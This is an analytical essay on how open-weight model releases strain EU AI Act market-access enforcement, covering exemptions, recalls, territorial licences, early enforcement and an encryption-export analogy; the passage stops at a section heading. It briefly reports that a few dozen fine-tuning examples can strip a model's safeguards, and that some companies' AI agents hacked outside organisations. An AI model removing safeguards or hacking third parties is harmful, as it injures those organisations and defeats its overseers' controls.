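# Do open-weight AI releases erode regulation that relies on market access?

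## How market-access rules get their force, and what published weights change

A market-access rule is a legal requirement that a company must meet before offering a product in a territory. The European Union (EU) regulates chemicals, toys and medical devices this way, and the AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the approach to artificial intelligence. A developer in California or Hangzhou has to follow the EU's rules only if it wants European customers, and it risks losing the right to serve them if it doesn't comply.

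Market-access regulation relies on the assumption that a product leaves the market when its seller does. Hosted AI services fit that assumption well because people reach the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, while the model stays on computers the operator controls. The operator can monitor it, alter it overnight or switch it off for a whole country.

Market-access rules do not fit models with published weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone may download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new examples). They avoid "open source" because many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the code. They write that such a release has "no undo button", since people can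 go on copying the files indefinitely. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the core regulatory problem is that people can run and adapt the model on their own machines without continuing to depend on a central provider.

Whether such releases erode regulation depends on what it means for a rule to bind, and a rule can bind in three separate ways. It can lead the developer to change what it releases, for instance by retraining the model or holding it back. It can get commercial users inside the jurisdiction to comply, whatever the developer does. And it can bring the copies already in circulation under control. If every bank in Frankfurt obeys a law while hobbyists trade the files, the law has worked on commercial users but not on circulating copies, and it may not have affected the developer at all.

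### One model's route to its users

Suppose a laboratory outside the EU trains a language model, then launches a chatbot app and publishes the weights on the same day. EU law calls this laboratory the provider, because it developed the model and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making a product available in the Union for the first time, whether paid or free, so giving the weights away does not in itself exempt the laboratory. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the AI Act without breaking it, notes that providers carry the largest share of the Act's duties. A regulator can order a provider to hand over documents, correct a fault or pay a fine, and EU authorities can even order a recall, but all of these powers depend on the provider responding.

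The laboratory now needs distributors, so it submits the app to Apple's and Google's stores and uploads the weights to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes them. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Regulators can try to have either kind of intermediary drop the product. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) write in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, can oblige intermediaries to stop offering certain products. If an app store complies, new users lose an easy way into a service that the laboratory still runs, whereas if a hub complies, they lose only one source of a file that other people already hold and can upload elsewhere.

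Inference hosts run models on their own computers for paying customers. They can run an open-weight model without the laboratory's help if they have the file and enough chips. A regulator with authority over a host can order it to stop serving the model, filter the outputs or keep records of use, and the host can comply because the model runs on its machines. Hosts are a real point of control for the largest open-weight models, since few users own hardware that can run them. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, the specialised chips that such models run on.

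A business then builds the model into a product, such as a tool that sorts job applications. It may rent the model from a host or run a copy itself, and if it trains that copy further, it has made a derivative model. The AI Act calls the business a deployer and sometimes transfers the provider's duties to it, for instance when it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Because the business has an address, a bank account and customers, a regulator can order it to stop using the tool or to tell applicants about it. Gomes finds that legal responsibility is most concrete around this stage, where firms that deploy modified models face product liability in the EU and platforms that host models face liability of their own. Gomes concedes that liability does not cover non-commercial misuse.

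A company's formal compliance also may not reflect what its staff do. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, which Gomes cites, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against the rules. That figure mostly concerns ordinary chatbots and includes mere suspicion, so it is weak evidence about the use of downloaded models.

The end user may be a customer of that business, or someone who downloads the model directly from the hub to a laptop. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware, where a cloud company cannot monitor their use. The Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026, came with official deployment instructions and compressed variants for local use. A regulator can warn someone who runs a model locally, or punish a harmful use if it learns of one. But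 it has no supplier to give orders to, because nobody is providing a continuing service.

### Why a foreign firm obeys at all

European inspectors have no authority in China, so EU law reaches foreign firms through the business they have, or want, in Europe. In certain circumstances, the AI Act requires non-EU providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone to deal with. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm briefing written after the Act's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, stresses that this representative does more than receive mail and takes on duties and liability.

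Market access comes with information duties. A provider must document its work, and authorities can demand to see the documents. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act set a separate fine of up to €10 million or 2% of global turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The heaviest fines in the Act as passed reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

Regulators back fines with the threat of exclusion from the market. In *Exporting Standards*, the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2014) argues that a jurisdiction can force firms to adjust only if shutting them out of its market would impose significant costs on them. All of these measures are weaker against a company that has nothing in the territory. The company may have no representative to receive the order, and a regulator will struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no European assets or income.

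Bradford describes the firm's choice as a comparison: it complies when the benefits of access outweigh the costs of adjustment. Adding the chance of enforcement and the size of the fine turns this into a rough formula. Let V be the profit from lawful access to the market, F the fine that a regulator can actually collect, C the cost of complying, and p the chance that enforcement comes. A firm that complies ends up with V − C. A firm that ignores the rule keeps V with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it loses V and pays F, so its expected result is (1 − p)V − pF. Complying is the better choice when

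p × (V + F) > C

The three firms below are invented, and so are their figures. In each case p is 0.5 and C is €20 million.

| Invented firm | V | F | p × (V + F) | Complies? | Complies only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller of hosted access | €200m | €15m | €107.5m | Yes | 0.09 |
| Laboratory that only publishes weights | €2m | €0 | €1m | No | No possible value |
| Developer that does both | €40m | €15m | €27.5m | Yes | 0.36 |

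The laboratory that only publishes weights would refuse to comply even if enforcement were certain, because it would lose €2 million to save €20 million. It has no reason to withdraw from Europe either, since withdrawing would earn it nothing and ignoring the rule earns an expected €1 million. Market-access rules ordinarily have withdrawal as a fallback. When complying would cost a conventional seller more than the market is worth, the seller leaves and takes its product with it, so the regulator has at least kept a non-compliant product out. If the product is a published file, the seller's departure does not keep it out.

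The result depends heavily on C, the cost of compliance. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate of as much as €400,000 for bringing some AI systems into compliance. At that cost, the invented laboratory would comply, because it has €1 million at stake. Publishing weights therefore weakens some rules more than others. A laboratory that would ignore a duty to retrain its model may still comply with a duty to write a document or name a contact.

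A value of 0.5 for p is probably generous to the regulators. The nearest large precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung report an estimated 91 fines in its first year and 990 by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. They also cite a 2021 Irish Council for Civil Liberties report that found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many large technology firms have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. For the AI Act, the European Commission expected 1 to 25 extra staff in each member state. The large seller in the table would comply even if p were one in ten, but the developer that does both would stop complying if p fell to one in three.

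That developer's hosted business gives the regulator leverage over how it handles the weights only if the law lets the regulator punish the business for what the published files contain. If the developer can keep a compliant service for Europeans and treat the weights as a separate product, it risks almost no profit over the weights, much like the laboratory that sells nothing.

The formula leaves out pride, pressure from a home government and the convictions of the people who run the laboratory. It may also understate V, because a developer could want European companies to build on its model. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that makers of general-purpose models might meet some EU requirements so that products built on those models would comply with them by default. This gives a regulator leverage over the developer only to the extent that European firms avoid models that break the rules.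 The formula applies to those firms too, but their V is the value of their home market and a court can reach their assets, so they may well comply even if the developer does not.

### The Brussels effect, condition by condition

EU rules have often changed products far outside Europe. Bradford (2012) named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect*. In her account, firms adopt EU standards to keep their European customers, then apply them everywhere to avoid running two systems. Governments elsewhere sometimes copy the rules, but the central mechanism does not depend on treaties or foreign legislation. Bradford sets five conditions. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the institutional capacity to make and enforce rules, and a political preference for strict ones. It must regulate things that cannot easily move away. The firm's production or conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that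 the firm cannot lawfully, technically or profitably keep different standards for different markets.

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to AI in 2022, working from the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They split the firm's reasoning into two decisions: whether to stay in the EU, and, if so, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere or make a second, non-compliant one. For the second decision, they compare the profits each option would earn outside the EU. The compliant product earns its revenue there less the running costs of compliance. A non-compliant version earns its revenue less its own running costs, the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules and the cost of maintaining two products. They judged a worldwide effect likely for medical devices and some systems that manage workers, and possible for general-purpose models. Their analysis was mainly about products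 that firms sell or operate, and several of its steps lead to different results for published weights, which anyone can keep.

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounts for at least 15% of the global AI market, which is ample reason for a commercial seller to stay. In Bradford's account, however, the EU's leverage over a firm depends on how much the firm sells there compared with elsewhere. When the EU set rules for recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars, Japanese and Korean manufacturers with a strong European presence adapted, while American carmakers, who sold virtually nothing in Europe, were hardly affected. A laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe is in the same position as the American carmakers. *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study of the Chinese developer that told Italy's regulator EU law did not apply to it, concludes that this kind of leverage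 fails when a company treats Western markets as optional. DeepSeek is an imperfect test because it also ran a hosted service with European users, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a developer without one.

The EU keeps its lawyers, its inspectors and its power to fine, but its strongest sanction loses its usual effect, because excluding a firm from the market no longer excludes a model whose weights are published. The EU can still regulate companies inside the Union, so a regulator with limited staff may achieve more by pursuing an inference host in Dublin than a laboratory that does not respond.

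Published weights don't reduce the EU's preference for strict rules, but strictness is no longer purely an advantage. In Bradford's theory, the strictest standard prevails because firms that need the market have to meet it. But each further demand also raises C, and a firm with little at stake in Europe will refuse to comply sooner than one with a great deal at stake.

Published weights most weaken the theory's condition that the target of regulation cannot move. Consumers stay put, which is why food and privacy rules hold better than taxes on mobile capital. Siegmann and Anderljung compare AI to restaurants, since EU residents do not emigrate to dine more cheaply when prices rise. They add that buyers could substitute at practically no cost if imports fell outside the rules, but they were reassured that the draft covered imports. A download is an import too, but it passes no customs post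 and may leave no invoice, so consumers can obtain a model from abroad without moving. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that a model built in one country can easily be carried across borders by others, and that open weights are accessible anywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought business buyers were more likely than consumers to leave the EU to escape a rule, though they expected moving existing operations to be very costly. With open weights, escaping a rule becomes easiest for private individuals, who can do so without leaving home, while a hospital or an employer still has premises and records in the territory.

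Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, credits non-divisibility with "the most analytical work" in the theory, but hosted services often don't meet this condition because firms can divide them. Firms can recognise European customers by their internet addresses and show them a notice or withhold a feature. Tesla once reduced the functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Film distributors similarly divide their markets with region codes on DVDs. Division becomes expensive when a rule affects the foundations of a product, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". The developer must then collect different data or train a second model, and it loses the savings from building only one.

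Even hosted models can be hard to divide by region. Slaughter and May, a law firm whose verdict on a Brussels effect for the AI Act is "mixed", cites Anthropic's decision to watermark the text its models produce for all customers worldwide. Anthropic linked the decision to the AI Act, but the firm suspects that saving computing power may have been the stronger motive, since running separate models for separate regions takes more of it.

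The developer of an open-weight model can post a compliant version for Europe and another for everyone else, and the second costs almost nothing to maintain. But once others have copied the second version, the developer cannot keep it out of Europe. If an obligation concerns what is in the weights, the developer can dependably meet it only by releasing only compliant versions, wherever they are posted. A developer that complies therefore does so for all users, including those in countries with no such rule. This makes the Brussels effect stronger for that developer than for a hosted service, whose operator can offer different versions in different places.

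The same feature also makes compliance less likely. A company that hosts its model can limit any features or performance lost to a European rule to its European product, but a developer that publishes a single file must accept the loss in every market, and that loss is part of C. If the requirement makes the model less attractive to users in India or the United States, the developer weighs the risk of losing them against its European earnings, which may be very small.

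Bradford's example of legal non-divisibility shows that the outcome depends on who can stop the transaction. American authorities had cleared General Electric's proposed $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, but the EU's prohibition blocked it worldwide because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. An open-weight release is just as indivisible, but one permissive jurisdiction is enough to make it available worldwide, because people everywhere can obtain the file if the laboratory may publish at home. Stricter European rules spread with the file only when the developer has its own reason to follow them.

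Even when a developer complies for everyone, the weights carry only part of what a rule requires. Changes to the training data and the removal of a capability travel with the weights, but a representative in Brussels, an incident report or a promise to monitor use does not. The developer also has much less control over what people run than over what they download, because users can undo some of its work. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes can be enough to remove a model's built-in safeguards.

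## What the EU AI Act can require of a model anyone can download

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that uses one, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. A laboratory that uploads weights is publishing a model, so its duties come from the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, provided that releasing the weights for free counts as placing the model on the market.

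The European Commission explained how it reads that chapter in guidelines of 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it will base its enforcement on them. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the exemptions for open-source models.

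### When an upload counts as placing on the market

Under Article 3(9) of the Act, a release counts as placing on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines treat supply through a programming interface, a cloud service, an app or a "public catalogue, hub or repository" as placing on the market. The developer remains the provider when another company runs the repository, so Hugging Face does not take on a developer's duties by hosting its model.

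The term "commercial activity" leaves some room for interpretation. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) cites recital 103 of the Act, under which posting an open model on a public repository is not monetisation. The recital gives developers limited help, because monetisation affects whether a model qualifies for an exemption, and a model can be on the market without earning anything. A student who posts an experiment may well fall outside the Act, but a company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid service would struggle to call the release non-commercial.

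The Act's chapter on general-purpose models covers even quite small ones. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, typically takes about that much computation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

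Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, equates the higher threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters. The conversion is loose because compute also depends on the amount of training text. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. With 24 trillion tokens, the same model would just exceed it.

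Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters but cannot tell from the file how many tokens the model was trained on. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) objects that a developer can assert a figure below the threshold and that regulators cannot check it. This is somewhat overstated, since the Commission can demand documents and can designate a model as carrying systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its compute. Still, both routes take work, and regulators start from the developer's own declaration.

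Many popular open models have not yet reached their deadline to comply. Models that came onto the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, have until 2 August 2027, and their providers need not retrain them if that would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Newer models have had to comply from their first day on the market.

### What the open-source exemptions remove

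Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act, but Yew and colleagues note that the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots. A firm that sells a tool for sorting job applications cannot avoid the high-risk rules by publishing its code.

Open-source models are partially exempt under Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The table follows the Commission's FAQ. The AI Office, listed in the table's first row, is the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

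| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
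| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

A non-EU laboratory with a qualifying open model thus keeps two duties but does not need a representative in the EU to answer for them. The exemption removes the Commission's point of contact for the developers that are hardest to reach.

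The Commission reads the conditions for the exemption strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, so a model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or charges companies with very many users. The licence may include narrow, proportionate safety restrictions. The developer must publish the architecture and usable instructions along with the weights, and may not require payment for the model or tie it to a compulsory support contract. The developer may charge for optional services, which suggests that it can sell hosted access to the model and still qualify for the exemption.

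Yew and colleagues had warned that the Act never precisely defines a free and open-source licence, which invites "open-washing", where developers claim the benefits of openness while withholding documentation or restricting access. The guidelines, published the following month, close much of that gap for models, but developers still judge for themselves whether they qualify. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of pages on Hugging Face, suggests that many judge wrongly or do not consider the question. It cites earlier research finding that fewer than half of the models there had a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. When owners did mention the AI Act, they often claimed to comply or passed responsibility to the user in a couple of sentences, without explaining how anyone had met the requirements.

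A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, no matter how open its licence is. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are transparent by nature, and outsiders can indeed learn much of what the documentation would contain from published weights with good instructions. But the additional duties for models with systemic risk address the model's reach and its possible effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. Publishing the weights does not reduce the reach or the possible effects, and it probably extends the reach.

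The developer of an open-weight model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but the full duties apply unless the Commission agrees. Some of these duties are poorly suited to models whose weights are public. Protecting the weights from theft serves little purpose after release, and the developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

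### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and request measures under Article 93. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Open weights make one of these powers, evaluation, easier to use. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes requests for access through programming interfaces or source code. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office has had difficulty getting such access to several closed frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The AI Office can download a model from a public hub and test it without anyone granting access, though it would still need the developer's help to learn about the training data. Staffing may limit evaluations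 more than access does, since the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people.

The strongest measures are in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but it can request restriction, withdrawal or recall whenever necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can make commitments offered there legally binding.

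All of these requests go to the provider, which is enough for a hosted service because the provider still controls the model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalls on 11 September 2026 in response to a question about OpenAI's agents, which run on computers that OpenAI controls or rents.

Withdrawing an open-weight model fairly plainly means that the developer deletes its own repositories and stops offering new copies. Recall concerns copies that people already have. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the Commission applies that definition to models by analogy, the developer can't carry out most of these measures for a downloaded file. A user who sends the file back still has a copy, and ordinary weights contain no switch that would let the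 developer disable them remotely. Only whoever is running the model can take it out of service.

The definition of a recall depends on a measure's aim, however, so a provider might satisfy a request without recovering every copy. The Commission could plausibly ask the provider to publish a warning, write to known business customers and ask other hubs to remove mirrors. Companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators and insurers would often respond to such a notice. Private users could ignore it without consequence, so on this reading a recall would work mainly as a warning to commercial users.

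Revoking the licence is little more effective. The MIT licence, a permissive licence common among open-weight developers, has no clause that lets the developer cancel it for people who already have the software. More restrictive licences sometimes include one. Tencent's terms for its Hunyuan Image 3.0 model let the company terminate the licence of a user who breaks them, and that user must then delete the model. But Tencent can use this power only if it learns of a breach.

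EU legislators came close to acknowledging the problem in 2026. The Omnibus added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It covers systems designed for that purpose, and systems where such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable safeguards. An open-source licence does not exempt a system, but recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits what a provider must do after users get round the safeguards. Corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

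Under that wording, a developer can argue that it has no reasonable way to correct copies it no longer controls, and a regulator can answer that the developer knew this before release and should have taken more care then. Recital 12 lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and a developer has to do both before it publishes the model, regardless of how much survives users' later modifications.

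### Licences that exclude Europe

Some developers try to stay out of the Act's reach by refusing Europeans a licence. Tencent (2025) released Hunyuan Image 3.0 under terms that exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users there may not run, copy, modify or distribute the model, or display its output, and the terms describe any such use as "unlicensed and unauthorized". Hong Kong law governs the agreement, and only Hong Kong courts may hear disputes. The same document lists Hugging Face and GitHub among the sites where Tencent published the files. Both sites serve European visitors, and the licence does not stop them from downloading the files.

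Meta applies a narrower restriction to the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, which process images as well as text. It does not license them to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in France, but a French company is not allowed to build the same app.

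Under the Commission's guidelines, this difference can determine who counts as a model's provider. When a firm outside the EU builds someone else's model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission generally treats the model's original developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the firm becomes the provider of the model as well as the system, and takes on the duties that go with it. Tencent's wording seems clear enough to have this effect. Meta's terms permit the sale of such products to Europeans, so Meta would have a much weaker case for passing the duties on.

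The law is less clear when a developer's licence excludes Europe but the file stays on a hub that Europeans use. The upload suggests that the model has been placed on the EU market, despite the clause. The Court of Justice has yet to settle the question, so a cautious developer would also block European downloads where the hub allows it. The clause is also risky because a licence that bars use in 29 countries, as Tencent's does, is not free and open-source in the Commission's sense. Tencent's licence also requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. If the exclusion failed, Tencent would owe all the provider duties, with no open-source exemption.

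Neither Tencent nor Meta is known to have sued anyone for breaking these territorial clauses, and they have little reason to. The clauses help a developer show a regulator that it did not offer the model in Europe, even if Europeans ignore them. A lawsuit would cost money and draw attention to use that the developer says it never allowed.

Cerqueira Da Costa sees Meta's approach as a failure of European leverage because the EU got neither a compliant model nor an effective barrier, since people could still download the model through Ollama. This argument is convincing for private users but weaker for a bank or a carmaker, whose lawyers read licences and whose customers ask about them. He also calls the model illegal under the EU's privacy law, but that claim goes beyond his evidence, because Meta itself chose not to offer the licence.

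### A Chinese model in a Berlin product

A hypothetical case shows how these rules divide obligations. A laboratory in Hangzhou publishes a language model under the MIT licence, and a firm in Berlin downloads it, fine-tunes it on old job applications and sells a tool that ranks candidates. The laboratory's part is realistic, since DeepSeek released two versions of its V4 model with open weights under the MIT licence on 24 April 2026, according to the research report *DeepSeek V4*.

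By altering the model, the Berlin firm may have become the provider of a new one. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the laboratory used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Berlin firm would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴ to qualify as a provider. A fine-tuning run of 10²¹ FLOP is one two-thousandth of that threshold.

If the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model without systemic risk, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with it. Here that is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, sixty times lower than the true threshold. The Berlin firm is still well below it, but a company doing heavy retraining might not be. A laboratory that does not disclose its training compute can therefore leave its European users with a stricter test than one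 that does. Even a firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, not the whole model.

The table sets out who owes what.

| | MIT licence, below 10²⁵ FLOP | MIT licence, systemic risk | Licence that clearly excludes the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou laboratory | Copyright policy and training summary | All provider duties, including an EU representative, evaluations and incident reports | Probably nothing under the model chapter, if the exclusion holds |
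| Berlin firm, for the model | Nothing | Nothing | Probably all provider duties for the laboratory's model |
| Berlin firm, for its product | The rules for high-risk systems | The rules for high-risk systems | The rules for high-risk systems, and it has no licence for the model |

The last column describes a different licence, because the MIT licence allows use anywhere and so can't include a territorial ban. "Probably" is needed there because the Commission's example of shifted duties concerns a downstream firm outside the EU, and the Berlin firm is inside it. The same reasoning should apply, since otherwise a model in a European product could have no responsible provider, but this is an inference.

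If it does apply, the Berlin firm must summarise training data it has never seen and adopt a copyright policy for work that someone else has finished. It also risks a claim from the laboratory. A sensible firm would choose another model. The exclusion rule therefore does keep some models out of European products, by making the local buyer responsible for the absent developer's obligations.

The firm's product duties barely depend on the licence. Tools that rank job applicants are high-risk systems, and under the Omnibus the rules for them apply from 2 December 2027. The firm will then have to manage risks, test its data and prepare technical documentation, and it will need information from the model's developer in Hangzhou to do so. Article 25(4), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree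 in writing on the information and help the maker needs. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models.

On paper, the Hangzhou laboratory owes the Berlin firm a written agreement even though it gave the model away. But the firm has no contract to give it leverage, only the model file and a licence that disclaims all warranties. The laboratory might cooperate if it wants European business, but if it doesn't reply, the firm has to test the model itself or switch to another.

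German authorities would ordinarily supervise the Berlin firm's product, while the Commission would supervise the laboratory. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but the Berlin firm built on another company's model.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers. One set of requests dealt with the safety and security of the most advanced models, and the other mainly with copyright and transparency.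 False or incomplete answers can lead to fines.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, and Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies when she announced the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) was the first press report to name OpenAI and Anthropic, on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to incidents in which the companies' agents had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. None of these reports mentions a fine, a restriction or a recall.

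No named recipient is Chinese, and none is known to have received a request because of an open-weight release. Some Chinese developers probably did receive requests. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) adds that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or had published no training summary. In early August that description fitted almost every large Chinese laboratory, though this does not prove that any of them received a request.

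Signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to demonstrate compliance with the model chapter, and the list of signatories shows more clearly which companies want to work with the EU. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them and calls Meta the most prominent company to refuse. He names no Chinese signatory, though his list is incomplete. The European Commission has told companies that do not sign to expect more requests for information. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes the signatories as "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models.

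A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. Huxiu counted about 190 signatories in August 2026, including Meta, but no Chinese model developer. Lenovo, the computer maker, was the only Chinese company named. Huxiu speculates that Chinese laboratories may be wary of promoting their weights in Europe while Beijing considers restricting their export.

Training summaries provide the best evidence so far of whether open-weight developers change anything in response to the Act. The Act requires a summary for every general-purpose model, and developers must use the Commission's template. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin searches for the summaries and grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reports a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. AIAL's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*,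 lists 80 summaries, including ones from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

DeepSeek has now written a training-data summary, although it once told Italy's regulator that EU law did not apply to it. Tencent wrote one for its Hy3 model, despite having excluded Europe from the licence of another model. These summaries are hard to reconcile with Cerqueira Da Costa's claim in April 2026 that developers such as DeepSeek operated entirely beyond the EU's reach. He had a serious precedent in Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators, but writing a summary costs far less than paying a fine or redesigning a product.

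The timing suggests that the start of enforcement and the August requests prompted the new summaries, but it does not prove this. AIAL's researchers found summaries very hard to locate, even on Google's and Anthropic's websites, so some of the Chinese documents may have existed before August. DeepSeek may also have acted to protect its hosted business in Europe.

The content is also thin. AIAL gives DeepSeek-V4's summary a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. DeepSeek's model card for V4 describes one of its two main categories of pre-training data only as publicly available information on the internet. The best marks went to European open-model projects such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France, so openness does not explain the poor grade. Western companies have gaps too. They developed all 46 models that AIAL lists as needing a summary but apparently lacking one, including OpenAI's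 open-weight GPT-OSS. Moonshot's Kimi K3, billed at its launch as the world's largest open-weight model, and Alibaba's Qwen models appear neither among the 80 summaries AIAL found nor on its list of missing ones.

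## What happened when states restricted encryption software

The AI Act's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how well a rule can control a published file over ten or twenty years. Encryption software has a record that long. From the early 1990s to 2000, the United States tried to keep strong encryption programs from leaving the country while people copied them across the internet, a dispute that became known as the crypto wars. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) treats encryption as one of four precedents for AI and finds important differences between governing physical and nonphysical assets.

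### Why the limit was 40 bits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the United States listed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits alongside arms on its Munitions List, and the State Department administered the controls. A company needed a licence to sell such a product abroad. Officials also counted posting such a program online, where foreigners could download it, as an export.

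A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Forty bits allow 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second, as a home machine could in 2004, can try them all in just under 13 days, and on average finds the right one in half that time. A thousand such computers need at most about 18 minutes. The 40-bit limit therefore let American companies sell foreigners software that protected against snooping by a colleague, but hardly against an intelligence agency.

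A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as much work to break as a 40-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that could break one. A home computer would need about 10²⁵ years to break a 128-bit key. Encrypting with the longer key takes almost no extra computing time, so any competent programmer with a description of a strong cipher could supply the encryption that the law restricted.

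### PGP, Clipper and the courts

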